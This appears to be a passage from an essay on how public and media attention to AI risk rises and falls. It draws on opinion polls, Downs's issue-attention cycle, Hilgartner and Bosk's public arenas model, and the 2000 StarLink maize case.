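Pew's 2025 survey found that 95 per cent of Americans had heard of AI, but that figure does not show how many had heard that machines might displace people. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask people which risks they had heard of, without first naming any. Pew did ask people to describe AI's risks in their own words, which is a better method because the interviewer does not supply the answer.

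The four questions in the table show that belief is hard to measure. Looking at behaviour helps only sometimes. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, although most of the full sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Someone could fear extinction and still use a chatbot, because giving it up would mean losing something useful and would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, though SmarterArticles treats the survey result as a puzzle.

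Most Americans do not rank takeover by machines first among the dangers of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News found the same order. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate 13 problems that AI might cause, and surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and threats to privacy came near the top.

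An older example shows that people can keep a belief after it stops being a priority. Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute in Washington, reviewed a decade of polls and found that public support for protecting the environment had lasted. Yet when pollsters asked people to name the country's biggest problems, they rarely mentioned pollution anymore because they had started to think about other things.

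### Downs's cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs had predicted something close to this while excitement about the environment was still fresh. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" and does not follow changes in the problems themselves.

In the first stage the problem exists and may alarm some experts, but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event makes people suddenly aware of it, and they are alarmed but confident that somebody can fix it. In the third stage they learn what they would have to give up to solve it. Often the problem comes from something that millions of people enjoy, as smog comes from cars. Interest declines in the fourth stage because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and others get bored, and another problem is usually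 becoming news. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention. But the offices and programmes created during the excitement survive, so Downs expected attention to stay higher on average than before the cycle began.

Downs's first two stages resemble the staged account, in which experts worry before the public does. But the staged account ends once the public is aware, whereas Downs predicted that the public would then lose interest while the problem remained unsolved.

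*The New York Times* series shows that coverage can fall a long way, as it did between 1987 and 1995. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, so it seems that reporters lost interest in a technology that had disappointed them. De Garis's explanation for lulls fits this one better than Downs's, since nobody had been discouraged by working out what it would take to control dangerous machines.

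Downs's idea about what survives a cycle is more helpful. Joy's article left no new institution to maintain attention on the subject, and coverage of it soon faded. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 left research grants and several institutes, and those of 2023 left government testing bodies. These organisations publish reports, employ people whom journalists can call and organise letters, so each later burst of attention could start from a higher level. The staged account doesn't explain this, since it treats groups only as a means of bringing concerns to the media.

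*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, by the political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985), tested the idea on the American government. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every area of policy had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it.

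That figure is too high because Peters and Hogwood's decades are unequal. Their "1930s" lasted less than seven years, since the data begin in March 1933, while their "1970s" ran to the middle of 1982, which makes the later period look busier. In transport, for instance, the rate fell from about 2.2 changes a year before the 1960s peak to 1.8 a year after it, rather than rising. In welfare, which also peaked in the 1960s, the rate did roughly double. Their data therefore support Downs in some areas but not all.

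American opinion in September 2026 looked rather like the third stage. According to CBS News, people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the country had to develop it faster than China, and they hoped for medical discoveries. They had begun to consider what they would lose if AI development stopped. If the cycle holds, attention should drop over the next year or two, even if the models become more dangerous.

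The cycle may not apply to concern about AI. Downs thought it applied mainly to problems that hurt a minority, such as poverty, and that had lost their power to excite. Extinction would hurt everyone, though no one before it happened. AI also changes from month to month, and another break-in would give the press a new story. On the other hand, powerful companies and millions of users benefit from AI, and Downs thought such benefits made a problem hard to solve.

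### Competition for space

Nisbet and Huge review the objections to Downs's issue-attention cycle in a study of how American newspapers covered genetically modified crops. Critics said he had not explained what drives the cycle and had ignored competition between issues. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) built their public arenas model around that competition.

They used "arena" to mean a place where people argue about public problems, such as a newspaper, a television programme or a parliament. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, because a newspaper has only so many pages and reporters, and a legislature has only so many days. A problem that gains space usually pushes another out, unless the total space grows. A few problems become widely known, a larger number keep some attention because activists and professionals continue to work on them, and most get almost no notice.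 Attention in one arena also spreads to others, since reporters cover hearings and politicians read newspapers. A problem needs new drama to stay prominent.

Under this model, the coverage a warning gets depends partly on unrelated news. The same speaker making the same argument could fail in a busy month and succeed in a quiet one. Rival descriptions of the problem also compete within a subject. The staged account includes neither effect, because it follows a single idea to the public and leaves out everything else the public might be reading.

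The Swedish articles fit the second prediction fairly well. ChatGPT led newspapers to give AI much more space, and articles about both short-term and long-term risks increased, though those about short-term risks took more of the new space. In 2023 Emily Bender and her colleagues complained that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from present harms. That would almost have to be true if the space for AI were fixed, but when it is growing, both kinds of warning can gain, at least for a while.

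The StarLink affair of 2000 illustrates the first prediction well. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes it from the campaigners' side. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, suspected that maize approved only for animals had got into human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, sponsored by a coalition of advocacy groups. When the tests confirmed this, he searched a newspaper database for a sympathetic reporter and gave the story to one at *The Washington Post*. Food companies recalled millions of boxes.

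In the StarLink case, an advocacy group did give the press a warning, as the staged account says such groups do. Coverage of genetically modified crops reached a record level but was still modest compared with other science and food news. The disputed presidential election dominated the front pages that autumn, and editors mostly left StarLink to business and science reporters. In polls, public concern about the crops remained minimal.
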